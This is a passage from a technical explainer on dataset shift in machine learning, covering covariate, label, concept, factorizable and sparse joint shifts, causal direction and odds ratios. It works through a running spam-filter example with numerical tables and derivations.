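Schölkopf and colleagues also give an example in which X is Y plus independent noise, and both Y and the noise are uniformly distributed. Say Y lies between 0 and 10 and the noise between −1 and 1. The average of X given Y is Y, but predicting Y from X also requires knowing the range of Y. If X is 10.5, Y must lie between 9.5 and 10, so the best guess is 9.75. If Y instead ranges from 0 to 20, the same X means that Y lies between 9.5 and 11.5, and the best guess becomes 10.5. The rule for inferring Y from X has changed, even though Y still produces X in the same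 way.

The direction of causation therefore indicates which distributions we can expect to change on their own. Where X causes Y, P(X) can change while P(Y|X) stays the same, and vice versa. Where Y causes X, the same is true of P(Y) and P(X|Y). A model of P(Y|X) can do very well in either kind of problem as long as nothing changes, but Storkey warns that this is no evidence that it will do well after a shift.

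Schölkopf and colleagues tested one consequence of their assumption using semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled examples to the labelled training data. Unlabelled examples contain information only about P(X). If X causes Y, P(X) gives no information about P(Y|X), so unlabelled examples should not help; if Y causes X, they might. They sorted 31 regression datasets by causal direction, then reanalysed published results on them. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets where the target was a cause of some of the features (p = 0.016). On the nine where the features were causes of the target, it usually helped little (p = 0.65).

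This is only modest support for the assumption. With seven datasets, 0.016 is the lowest p-value their test can produce, and failing to find an effect in nine datasets does not show that there is none. The sorting also relied on their judgement. The test checks whether one factor contains information about the other, not whether the two change separately over time.

The assumption is weaker where people are part of the mechanism. A bank may tighten its lending rules because the mix of applicants has changed, and spammers adapt their emails to the filter. In such cases a change in one factor is a reason to expect a change in the other.

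### A rise in loss with two possible causes

Causal direction also matters after a model has failed, when its developers want to know which factor is to blame. Zhang and colleagues show that the loss alone can't settle this. They take the linear predictor φx, where φ is a fixed number, and the squared loss (y − φx)². They then compare two ways in which the data could arise:

- **Y causes X.** Y is normally distributed with mean μ₁ and variance 1, and X equals Y plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target, the mean of Y moves to μ₂.
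- **X causes Y.** X is normally distributed with mean μ₁ and variance 1, and Y equals X plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target, the mean of X moves to μ₂.

Write N for the noise. If Y causes X, the prediction error is Y − φ(Y + N) = (1−φ)Y − φN. The average of Y² is μ₁² + 1, and N is independent of Y, so

source risk = (1−φ)²(μ₁² + 1) + φ²

If X causes Y, the error is (X + N) − φX = (1−φ)X + N, and

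source risk = (1−φ)²(μ₁² + 1) + 1

Moving the mean replaces μ₁² with μ₂² and changes nothing else. Either way, the risk rises by

(1−φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²)

For example, let φ be 0.5 and let the mean move from 0 to 2. The risk rises by 0.25 × 4 = 1 in both cases. If Y causes X, it rises from 0.5 to 1.5, entirely because P(Y) changes. If X causes Y, it rises from 1.25 to 2.25, entirely because P(X) changes. The starting risks differ only because both noise terms have variance 1. If the noise in Y had variance φ², the two cases would have the same risk as each other both before and after the shift.

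Zhang and colleagues conclude that attributing a loss requires knowledge of the causal graph, a diagram of which variables cause which. But labelled data from both source and target contain more information than the loss. If Y causes X, the average of Y for a given X is halfway between X and the mean, so P(Y|X) changes when the mean does, while P(X|Y) stays the same. If X causes Y, P(Y|X) stays the same and P(X|Y) changes. With enough labelled pairs, someone could see which conditional stayed the same and identify the factor that changed, provided that only one mechanism changed.

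Source data alone would not reveal the direction. Schölkopf and colleagues discuss methods that infer it by checking in which direction the data fit a function plus independent noise. These methods fail here because the relation is linear and the variables are normally distributed.

### Hidden common causes

The causal argument so far assumes that one of X and Y causes the other and that nothing else causes both. Schölkopf and colleagues state this assumption, and Storkey sets possible common causes aside in a footnote to the smoking example. In practice, common causes are hard to rule out.

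Suppose that links don't make an email spam and spam doesn't lead to links, but that both depend on whether the email belongs to a bulk mailing. Half of all emails do. A bulk email has a link with probability 0.9 and is spam with probability 0.875, independently of each other. For other emails the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.125. These numbers reproduce the running table exactly. Now let bulk mailings grow from 50% to 80% of all emails:

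| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Q(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 0.1675 | 0.0925 | 0.26 |
| **X = 1** | 0.1075 | 0.6325 | 0.74 |
| **Q(Y)** | 0.275 | 0.725 | 1 |

Both marginals have changed, and so have both conditionals. The share of spam among emails without a link has risen from 0.2 to 0.36, and the share of ordinary emails with a link has risen from 0.2 to 0.39. The only real-world change was in the number of bulk mailings, but it changed both factors in both rows of the grid.

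### Selection

A shift can also come from how people collect the data, regardless of the causal direction between features and labels. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish cases by what an example's chance of entering the training set depends on. If it depends only on the features, the result can be a covariate shift. If it depends only on the label, the result can be a label shift. If it depends on both, any type of shift can result.

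Selection breaks the causal rule for both X → Y and Y → X problems. Suppose an analyst studying credit card fraud, which the rule's proponents class as an X → Y problem, keeps every fraudulent payment and a random 1% of the genuine ones. P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. This is label shift, which the rule excludes for X → Y problems. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses sampling by label in this way as its standard example of label shift, which it calls prior shift, and does not mention causes.

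Castro and colleagues give the opposite case. Skin cancer causes a lesion's appearance, so diagnosing it from photographs is a Y → X problem. But doctors send a patient for biopsy only if the lesion looks suspicious. A dataset with biopsy results therefore contains a biased selection of images but has the same P(Y|X) as lesions in general, which makes this a covariate shift by the formula.

Selection on both variables is harder to correct because it creates or distorts an association between them. Suppose a company trains its filter on an archive from which someone has deleted three quarters of the non-spam emails without a link. The deletion raises the share of spam among emails without a link from 20% to 50%, and the share of non-spam emails that have a link also rises from 20% to 50%. Castro and colleagues note that recovering the original relation is difficult without assumptions about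 how the selection worked.

These cases don't contradict the principle of independent mechanisms, which is about how data are generated, not how they are collected. But they show that causal direction can't be part of the definition of a shift type. It is more useful as evidence about which type to expect when the process generating the data changes and the sampling doesn't.

### When the direction is unclear or mixed

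Castro and colleagues propose testing whether a medical image causes its label by asking if the label would have been different had someone digitally edited the image beforehand. If so, the image causes the label. The same photographs can give different answers depending on how they were labelled. A biopsy result doesn't depend on the photograph of a lesion, so predicting it is a Y → X problem. If a doctor instead labels the lesion "benign" or "suspicious" by looking at the photograph, editing the photograph could change the label, so the problem is X → Y.

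The test doesn't settle every case. Labels taken from a radiologist's report may reflect blood tests the radiologist had seen as well as the image. Castro and colleagues also ask whether an expert's reading that nearly always matches the biopsy could stand in for the disease itself, which would reverse the direction from X → Y to Y → X. Zhang and colleagues treat Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, as X → Y because pathologists produced the labels by looking at the images. Someone who regards those labels as a record of the tumour could argue for Y → X, and would then attribute lost accuracy to changes in P(Y) and P(X|Y) rather than in P(X) and P(Y|X).

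Many problems have features of both kinds. Contact with an infected person is a cause of flu, and fever is an effect of it. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) analyses this structure. With X₁ for the causes and X₂ for the effects, the joint distribution is

P(X₁, Y, X₂) = P(X₁) P(Y|X₁) P(X₂|Y)

For given values of both features, the probability of each label is proportional to P(Y|X₁) P(X₂|Y), which does not involve P(X₁). So if more people come into contact with the infection and nothing else changes, the result is a covariate shift, even though one of the features is an effect of the label. If the mechanism that produces fever changes, P(Y|X₁,X₂) generally changes too.

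*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) goes further and allows features that are causes of the label, effects of it, or share a cause with it. It assumes that the conditional distribution of the label given the features stays the same only for some subset of them. The blog post *Dataset Shifts* is more sceptical and argues that, because causal structures vary, the four types of Moreno-Torres and colleagues probably cover only a small part of the shifts that practitioners meet.

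### Are changes in both factors rare and insoluble?

Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention a change in both factors only "for completeness". They say the literature usually ignores such changes because they are rarer than the other types of shift and so hard that the researchers "currently consider them impossible to solve".

They offer no data for the claim that it is rare, and they suggest otherwise in their conclusion, where they write that adversaries in spam and fraud detection tend to produce general dataset shift, their term for a shift that fits none of the named types. The bulk-mailing example also shows that a single hidden cause can produce a double change. Later measurements on real datasets bear on how often this happens.

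With enough labelled examples from the target, anyone can train a new model, whatever has changed. Without them, adapting to the shift is impossible in general. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) explains that labelled source data and unlabelled target data don't determine how P(X|Y) has changed unless one restricts the possible changes.

*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* adopts such a restriction. P(Y) may change freely, but the features within each class may only be shifted and rescaled, by amounts that can differ between classes. The method estimates the class proportions and transformations that make the transformed training data match the unlabelled target features.

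Kun Zhang's lecture *A Causal Perspective of Learning under Heterogeneity* reports the results on satellite images of two separate areas. The table gives the share of misclassified examples:

| Method | Trained on area 1, tested on area 2 | Trained on area 2, tested on area 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20.73% | 26.36% |
| Correction for covariate shift | 20.73% | 25.32% |
| Correction for label shift | 20.41% | 26.28% |
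| Correction for changes in both P(Y) and X given Y | 11.96% | 13.56% |

Correcting for one marginal made almost no difference, while allowing both factors to change cut the error by more than 40% in each direction. One pair of areas can't show how well the restriction holds elsewhere, but it is enough to refute the general claim of impossibility.

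## Which shifts can occur alone and which force others

Within one factorisation, the marginal and the conditional can change separately. But P(X), P(Y|X), P(Y) and P(X|Y) all come from the same joint distribution, so a shift that changes one factor of P(X) P(Y|X) usually changes both factors of P(Y) P(X|Y), and vice versa.

### What a covariate shift changes

Suppose people start to put more links in their emails, so that P(X=1) rises from 0.5 to 0.8. As before, 80% of emails with a link and 20% of the others are spam. Multiplying the new P(X) by the old P(Y|X) gives the target:

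| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Q(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| **X = 1** | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| **Q(Y)** | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1 |

This is a covariate shift, but it has also raised P(Y=1) from 0.5 to 0.68. The new share of spam follows from the law of total probability:

Q(Y=1) = sum over all x of Q(x) P(Y=1|x) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, recommends this average for estimating the label marginal under covariate shift and warns against counting a classifier's predictions instead. In this example, the predictor "Y equals X" would mark 80% of the emails as spam, which is 12 percentage points above the true share.

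P(X|Y) has also changed. The share of spam that contains a link has risen from 0.80 to 0.64/0.68 = 0.94, and the share of ordinary mail that contains one has risen from 0.20 to 0.16/0.32 = 0.50.

### What a label shift changes

Let P(Y=1) rise from 0.5 to 0.8 while P(X|Y) stays the same. Because the running table is symmetric, the target is the table above with X and Y exchanged. The share of emails with a link rises to 0.68. The share of spam rises from 0.2 to 0.16/0.32 = 0.5 among emails without a link, and from 0.8 to 0.94 among those with one.

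P(Y|X) has changed, so this label shift is also a concept shift, although nobody has changed their mind about what spam is.

The change is easier to see in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The overall odds of spam rise from 0.5/0.5 = 1 to 0.8/0.2 = 4, and label shift multiplies the odds at every value of X by the same factor. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1 for emails without a link and from 4 to 16 for emails with one.

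The predictor "Y equals X" keeps its 80% accuracy under both covariate shift and label shift. Its overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies in the two rows, weighted by P(X), and also the average of its accuracies in the two columns, weighted by P(Y). A covariate shift changes only the row weights, and a label shift changes only the column weights. Since all four accuracies are 80% in the running table, neither shift changes the average. This depends on the table's symmetry. If the rows were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, 0.3, "Y equals X" would be right half the time without a link and three quarters of the time with one. Raising P(X=1) from 0.4 to 0.8 would then raise its accuracy from 60% to 70%.

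Even when a predictor is equally accurate under both shifts, a covariate shift leaves the more likely label for each x unchanged, whereas a label shift can change it. When 80% of emails are spam, those without a link are equally likely to be spam or not, so always predicting spam does as well as "Y equals X". If the share of spam rises to 90%, 69% of the emails without a link are spam. Always predicting spam is then right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for "Y equals X".

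### When the other marginal stays the same

With only two feature values, a covariate shift in the running example must change P(Y), because Q(Y=1) = 0.2 + 0.6 × Q(X=1). With three values, the effects can cancel. Let X be the number of links in an email (none, one, or several), and let P(Y=1|x) be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Now move probability from the middle value equally to the two ends:

| | No link | One link | Several links | Share of spam |
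|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Target** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

P(Y) has not changed, but P(X|Y) has: the share of spam with several links rises from 0.4 to 0.64.

In general, a covariate shift leaves P(Y) alone if the changes in P(X) cancel for every label:

sum over all x of (Q(x) − P(x)) P(y|x) = 0 for every y

With M feature values and K labels, P(X) can change in M − 1 independent directions, and the equation imposes at most K − 1 separate conditions. Whenever M is larger than K, some covariate shifts therefore leave P(Y) unchanged. An image classifier has far more possible inputs than labels, so many such shifts exist in principle. However, their effects on P(Y) must cancel exactly, and there is usually no reason to expect that from a real change in the inputs.

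P(Y) can also change while P(X) and P(X|Y) stay the same. Suppose that links appear in 20% of personal emails, 50% of newsletters and 80% of spam, and that the shares of the three kinds change from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Half of all emails contain a link both before and after the change. This is both a label shift and a pure concept shift, and it can't be detected from unlabelled emails. It can happen only when the feature distributions of the classes are linearly dependent, as they are here because newsletters have the same P(X|Y) as an equal mixture of the other two kinds. With only two labels, it would require features that carry no information about the label.

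### When covariate shift and label shift hold together

The density ratio w(x,y) = Q(x,y)/P(x,y) gives a simple test for each type of shift. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) cancels:

w(x,y) = Q(x) P(y|x) / (P(x) P(y|x)) = Q(x)/P(x)

The ratio is then a function of x alone. Conversely, suppose w(x,y) = u(x) for some function u. Summing Q(x,y) = u(x) P(x,y) over y gives Q(x) = u(x) P(x), and dividing the first equation by the second gives Q(y|x) = P(y|x). So covariate shift holds exactly when the ratio depends only on x, and by the same argument P(X|Y) stays the same exactly when the ratio depends only on y. Tasche (2023) proves the general version, which also covers continuous variables, in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*.

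If both conditionals stay the same, the ratio must be a function of x alone and also of y alone, so u(x) = v(y) for every pair that is possible under the source. When all pairs are possible, u(x) = v(y) = u(x′) for any two feature values x and x′ and any label y, so the ratio is constant. It must equal 1 because both tables sum to 1, so there is no shift. In a table without zeros, therefore, covariate shift and label shift exclude each other, every label shift is also a concept shift, and every covariate shift changes P(X|Y).

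This argument fails only if the zeros split the table into blocks that share neither a feature value nor a label. A single zero at X = 0, Y = 1 is not enough, because the other three cells still give u(0) = v(0) = u(1) = v(1). Suppose an animal classifier receives pictures taken on land, which show foxes or wolves, and pictures taken underwater, which show cod or seabass. If the proportion of underwater pictures grows and nothing else changes, the ratio has one value for land and another for water. Either the picture or the label alone determines which value applies, so both conditionals stay the same even if foxes are hard to tell from wolves.

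Deterministic labels are the extreme case, with one block per label. If every email with a link is spam and no other email is, P(X=1) and P(Y=1) are equal, so they have to change together. Any label shift is then also a covariate shift. But a covariate shift need not be a label shift when several feature values share a label. For example, a change in the mix of spam with one link and spam with several links would be only a covariate shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* advises using methods for label shift when both assumptions hold, because labels are usually much simpler than inputs.

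With deterministic labels, any change in P(Y|X) puts some of the target distribution outside the source's support. For example, when a health authority lowers the threshold for hypertension, a reading of 135 may get a diagnosis that previously had probability zero, so the ratio of target to source density is infinite for that pair.

Labels that are almost deterministic behave similarly. Suppose half of all emails are spam, and that 99.8% of spam and only 0.2% of ordinary mail contain a link. If the share of spam rises to 80%, the odds that an email without a link is spam still quadruple, but the probability rises only from 0.2% to 0.8%. He, Yang and Wang (2022) point out in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* that the usual test problems for adapting models to new data, such as recognising digits and objects, have nearly certain labels. A person's age is much less certain from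 a photograph. Success on the usual test problems may therefore be poor evidence of how well a method would work where the label is uncertain.

### Nine combinations

P(X) and P(Y|X) together determine the joint distribution, so every shift changes at least one of them. The same is true of P(Y) and P(X|Y). At least two of the four distributions must therefore change in any shift. Each factorisation allows three possibilities, which gives nine combinations, and an example exists for each:

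| | Only P(X) changes | Only Y given X changes | P(X) and Y given X change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only P(Y) changes** | more underwater pictures | fewer newsletters, with personal mail and spam in balance | ordinary label shift |
| **Only X given Y changes** | fewer emails with one link, with none and several in balance | the swapped table | more links, but the same share of spam |
| **P(Y) and X given Y change** | ordinary covariate shift | a lower threshold for hypertension | more bulk mailings |

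In a two-by-two table without zeros, the underwater case and the two balanced cases are impossible if the feature carries any information about the label, which leaves six cases.

The combination "more links, but the same share of spam" is easy to mistake for a covariate shift. Here is an example:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Q(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| **X = 1** | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
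| **Q(Y)** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

P(X) and P(Y | X) have both changed, although P(Y) has not. The share of spam has fallen from 80% to 62% among emails with a link and from 20% to 9% among the others. The rule "Y equals X", which labels an email as spam exactly when it has a link, is now right 68% of the time.

### Separating the association from the marginals

P(Y|X) reflects both how strongly X and Y are associated and how common each label is overall. That is why it changes when only the share of spam does. The odds ratio measures the association separately. In the running table, the odds of spam are 4 with a link and 0.25 without, and the odds ratio is 4/0.25 = 16. In terms of the cells,

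odds ratio = P(0,0) P(1,1) / (P(0,1) P(1,0))

A covariate shift multiplies each row of the table by its own constant, and a label shift does the same to each column. Each constant appears once in the numerator of the odds ratio and once in the denominator, so it cancels. The odds ratio is 0.16 × 0.64 / (0.04 × 0.16) = 16 after the covariate shift to P(X=1) = 0.8, and also 16 after the label shift. Swapping the association changes the odds ratio to 1/16.

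More familiar measures of association don't have this property. For example, the correlation between X and Y falls from 0.60 to 0.51 under the covariate shift, although P(Y|X) hasn't changed. Odds ratios are useful in medicine because they do have it. Researchers can recruit far more sick people than a random sample would contain and still estimate the population's odds ratio, as long as they choose people by illness alone.

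A larger table has several odds ratios. Number the feature values from 0 to M − 1 and the labels from 0 to K − 1, and compare each remaining cell with row 0 and column 0:

θ(x,y) = P(x,y) P(0,0) / (P(x,0) P(0,y)) for x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1

This gives (M−1)(K−1) odds ratios. P(X) takes M − 1 numbers and P(Y) takes K − 1, and the total is right:

(M−1) + (K−1) + (M−1)(K−1) = MK − 1

which is how many numbers determine a table of MK cells that sum to 1. With 1,000 feature values and 10 labels, P(X) takes 999 numbers, P(Y) takes 9 and the association takes 8,991.

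The feature marginal, the label marginal and the odds ratios can vary independently, because there is exactly one table for any choice of positive marginals and positive odds ratios. In the two-by-two case, let P(X=1) = a, P(Y=1) = b and P(X=1, Y=1) = t. The other cells are then a − t, b − t and 1 − a − b + t. As t increases over the range that keeps all four cells positive, the odds ratio rises continuously from 0 to infinity, so each positive odds ratio corresponds to exactly one t.

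For a larger table, we can start with 1 in every cell of row 0 and column 0 and the desired odds ratios in the other cells. We then rescale the rows to match the desired P(X), rescale the columns to match the desired P(Y), and repeat. Rescaling doesn't affect the odds ratios. Statisticians call this procedure iterative proportional fitting, and it always converges for tables without zeros.

To see that the result is unique, suppose that two tables Q and R have the same marginals and the same odds ratios. Equal odds ratios imply that R(x,y)/Q(x,y) = u(x) v(y) for some functions u and v. Therefore

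sum of (R − Q) log(R/Q) = sum of (R − Q) log u(x) + sum of (R − Q) log v(y) = 0

The first sum on the right is zero because Q and R have the same P(X), and the second is zero because they have the same P(Y). The sum on the left is therefore zero too. None of its terms is negative, so each must be zero. A term is zero only if R = Q in that cell, so the tables are identical.

Three numbers now describe each version of the spam table:

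| Table | P(X=1) | P(Y=1) | Odds ratio | Accuracy of "Y equals X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 80% |
| Covariate shift | 0.8 | 0.68 | 16 | 80% |
| Label shift | 0.68 | 0.8 | 16 | 80% |
| More links, same share of spam | 0.78 | 0.5 | 16 | 68% |
| More bulk mailings | 0.74 | 0.725 | 10.7 | 80% |
| Swapped association | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/16 | 20% |

Whether P(X) has changed "alone" depends on what else is held fixed. In a covariate shift, P(Y|X) stays the same and P(Y) follows from the new P(X). If P(Y) and the odds ratio stay the same instead, P(Y|X) has to change, as when links become more common but the share of spam doesn't change. Splitting the joint distribution into P(X), P(Y) and the odds ratio treats X and Y symmetrically, so it doesn't assume a causal direction, but these parts don't correspond to steps in generating the data, as the factors of the product rule do.

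### Factorizable joint shift

He and colleagues proposed a type of shift that includes both covariate shift and label shift. They call a shift factorizable if its density ratio is a function of x times a function of y:

w(x,y) = u(x) v(y)

Setting v(y) = 1 gives covariate shift, and setting u(x) = 1 gives label shift. In their example, a researcher wants to use a hospital's data to predict health from wealth in the whole population, but both sick people and rich people are over-represented in the hospital. Suppose sick people are four times as likely to appear in its records as equally wealthy healthy people, and rich people are twice as likely as poor people in the same health. Rich healthy people are then sampled at 2 times the rate of poor healthy people, poor sick people at 4 times that rate, and rich sick people at 8 times. The density ratio factorises because 8 = 2 × 4, but it depends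 on both wealth and health, so the shift is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift.

Every factorizable shift is a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Tasche gives a short proof in the 2026 paper and credits the observation to Dong, Jiang and Yang (2025). Let c be the sum of P(y) v(y) over all labels, and define an intermediate distribution L by

L(x,y) = P(x,y) v(y) / c

The ratio of L to P depends only on y, so the step from P to L is a label shift. The target is Q(x,y) = P(x,y) u(x) v(y) = L(x,y) × c × u(x), so the ratio of Q to L depends only on x, and the step from L to Q is a covariate shift. Applying u(x) first reverses the order of the two shifts. Conversely, any chain of covariate and label shifts is factorizable, because the density ratios of successive steps multiply.

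The table with more links and the same share of spam is an example. Its density ratios are 0.5 and 0.2 in the first row and 3 and 1.2 in the second, so we can take u(0) = 0.5, u(1) = 3, v(0) = 1 and v(1) = 0.4. If the label shift comes first, it lowers the share of spam from 50% to 29%. The covariate shift then raises the share of emails with a link from 37% to 78% and brings spam back to 50%. If the covariate shift comes first, it raises the share with a link from 50% to 86% and the share of spam from 50% to 71%. The label shift then lowers them to 78% and 50%. The order changes the size of each step but not the end result.

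The example also shows that two shifts can each be harmless alone but lower accuracy together. The label shift leaves the overall accuracy of "Y equals X" at 80%, but makes the predictor less accurate for emails with a link (62%) than for those without (91%). The covariate shift then makes emails with a link more common, so overall accuracy falls.

Factorizable shifts preserve all odds ratios, since u and v cancel just as the row and column constants do. The converse holds for tables without zeros. If every odds ratio stays the same, then w(x,y) = w(x,0) w(0,y) / w(0,0), a function of x times a function of y. Factorizable shifts are therefore exactly the shifts that change the marginals and keep the association. In a two-by-two table without zeros, exactly one factorizable shift produces any given pair of positive marginals. Tasche (2022) proves this for two labels and more general features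 in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*. If a bank knew the characteristics of its new borrowers, had the overall default rate from a central bank, and assumed that the association hadn't changed, it could use this result to work out the default rate for each kind of borrower.

A change in the association alone, such as the swapped table, is never factorizable. Tasche also proves this for two labels. The uniqueness argument for odds ratios extends the result to any finite number of labels and feature values, because a factorizable shift that keeps both marginals the same must leave the joint distribution unchanged. An increase in bulk mailings is not factorizable either, because it lowers the odds ratio from 16 to 10.7. So even a change in one hidden common cause can produce a shift that isn't factorizable.

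He and colleagues describe their assumption as statistical independence between feature bias and label bias. Tasche objects that it has little to do with independence and compares it to the separation of variables in differential equations. The objection is fair, because u and v are fixed functions, not random variables. In the hospital example, the density ratio factorises because being rich doubles the sampling rate for sick and healthy people alike. It would not factorise if being rich doubled the rate only for the sick.

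Nor are u and v the density ratios of the two marginals. In the example with more links, v(1)/v(0) is 0.4 although P(Y) hasn't changed. What v does describe is the change in P(Y|X):

Q(y|x) = v(y) P(y|x) / (sum over all labels z of v(z) P(z|x))

With two labels, every email's odds of being spam are multiplied by v(1)/v(0). In the example, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.1 for emails without a link and from 4 to 1.6 for emails with one. Since the factor is the same for every email, a model that ranks emails correctly by their probability of being spam still does so after the shift. Only the probabilities and any threshold based on them need correction. The correction requires one number, but unlabelled target data don't determine it without a further assumption.

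### Sparse joint shift

Another approach lets features and labels change together but limits how many features are involved. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years after the model was trained, more customers are leaving in some states and fewer in others. But among customers in the same state who made the same decision to stay or leave, age, wages and the other features have the same distribution as before.

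Divide the features into a small set Z and the rest, R. In the example, Z is the state. A sparse joint shift may change the joint distribution of Z and Y in any way, as long as P(R|Z,Y) stays the same. The density ratio then depends only on Z and the label:

w(x,y) = Q(z,y) / P(z,y)

Label shift is the special case in which Z is empty. If Z contains all the features, the definition allows every possible shift. The running example has only one feature, so it needs a second to illustrate a case between these two.

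Let R record whether the subject line is in capitals, which is true of 60% of spam and 10% of ordinary mail, with or without a link. Suppose the association between links and spam reverses, while the rate of capitals stays the same for each combination of link and label. This is a sparse joint shift with the link as Z, but it isn't factorizable, because the odds ratio between link and spam changes from 16 to 1/16. A predictor based on capitals remains 75% accurate after the shift, unlike one based on the link, whose accuracy changes.

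Sparse joint shift lets the association between features and label change, but only through a few features, while factorizable joint shift keeps that association fixed and lets the distribution of all the features change. Neither type includes the other. Suppose emails with both a link and capitals become three times as common relative to all others, and P(Y|X) stays the same for every combination of the two features. This is a covariate shift and therefore factorizable, but its density ratio depends on both features, so it isn't sparse with only one feature in Z.

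With two labels, the differences between these types show up in how they change the odds of Y = 1 at a given x. The new odds equal the old odds times w(x,1)/w(x,0), which gives:

| Type of shift | Density ratio depends on | Factor by which the odds change |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | x | 1 |
| Label shift | y | the same for every x |
| Factorizable joint shift | x and y, as a product | the same for every x |
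| Sparse joint shift | z and y | may vary with z |
| Any shift | x and y | may vary with x |

For sparse joint shift, Tasche derives the corresponding correction for any number of labels. In the example with capitals, the factor is 16 for emails without a link and 1/16 for emails with one, regardless of the subject line.

Covariate shift and sparse joint shift can also occur together. If only links become more common, and the use of capitals and the share of spam keep the same relation to links, the density ratio depends on z alone. Chen and colleagues call this sparse covariate shift. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) uses the name conditional probability shift for the case where P(Y|Z) changes and P(R|Z,Y) stays the same. The swapped association between links and spam is an example.

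## What can be told apart without new labels

Every shift so far has included a complete target table. In practice, people often have labels for the source data but not for the target. A spam filter's operator can count the links in this week's emails immediately, but learns which are spam only when someone reads them.

### One observation, many possible targets

Suppose that 68% of the target emails contain a link, compared with 50% in the source. Let a be the share of spam among target emails without a link, and b the share among those with one. Any values of a and b between 0 and 1 are consistent with the 68% figure, so the overall share of spam, 0.32a + 0.68b, could be anything from 0 to 1. So could the accuracy of the rule "Y equals X", which is 0.32(1 − a) + 0.68b. Counting more unlabeled emails would make the 68% figure more precise but wouldn't narrow down a or b.

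For this reason, Tasche in 2023 called estimating target label shares ill-posed unless one restricts the possible targets. Chen and colleagues make the same point about accuracy. Even if P(X) has not changed, P(Y|X) may have changed in any way, as in the swapped table.

Covariate shift is one possible restriction. It keeps a at 0.2 and b at 0.8, so

Q(Y=1) = 0.32 × 0.2 + 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.608

Label shift instead keeps the share of emails with a link at 80% for spam and 20% for ordinary mail. If q is the new share of spam, then

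0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.68

which gives q = 0.8. This is the label-shift target from the previous section, where half the emails without a link are spam. The same observation leads to two quite different targets:

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of spam** | 0.608 | 0.80 |
| **Share of spam without a link** | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| **Share of spam with a link** | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| **Accuracy of "Y equals X"** | 80% | 80% |

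The link counts give no reason to prefer either column, so choosing one requires other information, such as whether the features cause the label or how someone collected the data.

### What feature frequencies can refute

Now suppose that 90% of the target emails contain a link. Label shift would require 0.2 + 0.6q = 0.9, so the spam share q would be 1.17, which is impossible. Under label shift, the share of emails with a link must lie between 20%, when there is no spam, and 80%, when every email is spam. A small sample can fall outside this range by chance. If the true share were 80%, 38% of samples of ten emails would include at least nine with a link. But if 900 out of 1,000 emails contain a link, the observed share is about eight standard errors above 80%, and label shift can be rejected.

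Feature frequencies alone cannot refute covariate shift, because any Q(X) multiplied by the old P(Y|X) gives a valid joint distribution. Finding frequencies consistent with covariate shift is therefore not evidence for it, since any frequencies would have been consistent.

Label shift becomes easier to refute as the features can take more values. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) explains that under label shift, the target's feature distribution is a mixture of the classes' feature distributions. When the features can take many values, most distributions over them are not such mixtures. Tasche (2026) gives the example of a single numerical feature that is normally distributed within each of N classes. No mixture of these N distributions has N + 1 peaks, so a target distribution with that many peaks rules out label shift.

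Even one more binary feature can help distinguish label shift from a change in the features alone. In the previous section, 60% of spam and 10% of ordinary mail had a subject line in capitals, whether or not the email contained a link. Under label shift with q = 0.8, capitals should appear in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50% of the target emails. If instead only links became more common, and spam and capitals kept their old relation to links, capitals would appear in 40.4% of emails. In that case, an operator who assumed label shift would infer a spam share of 80% from the links but 60.8% from the capitals, so the assumption must be wrong.

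Tasche's 2023 paper proposes a general check of this kind. It divides both datasets into groups, such as age groups, estimates the label shares within each group, and combines the results. Under label shift, the combined estimate should agree with the one from the undivided data. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, suggest reweighting the source examples by their estimated label ratios and testing whether their features then match the target's. A match does not prove label shift, because data can fit label shift perfectly whether or not it occurred, as the 68% in the first example does.

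### Importance weighting for covariate shift

Someone who assumes covariate shift can correct for it by weighting the source data by the density ratio Q(x)/P(x). In the example, an email without a link gets the weight 0.32/0.5 = 0.64 and an email with one gets 0.68/0.5 = 1.36. The weighted share of spam in the source is then 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 1.36 = 0.608, which matches the estimate from the law of total probability. Tasche suggests using this as a cross-check on that estimate, because errors in the weights and errors in the model of P(Y|X) have different causes.

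Counting how often each value occurs doesn't work for complex features such as images. One solution is to mix equal numbers of source and target examples and train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's odds that an example came from the target are an estimate of the density ratio. In the spam example, an email with a link comes from the target with probability 0.68/(0.68 + 0.5) = 0.576, so the odds are 1.36.

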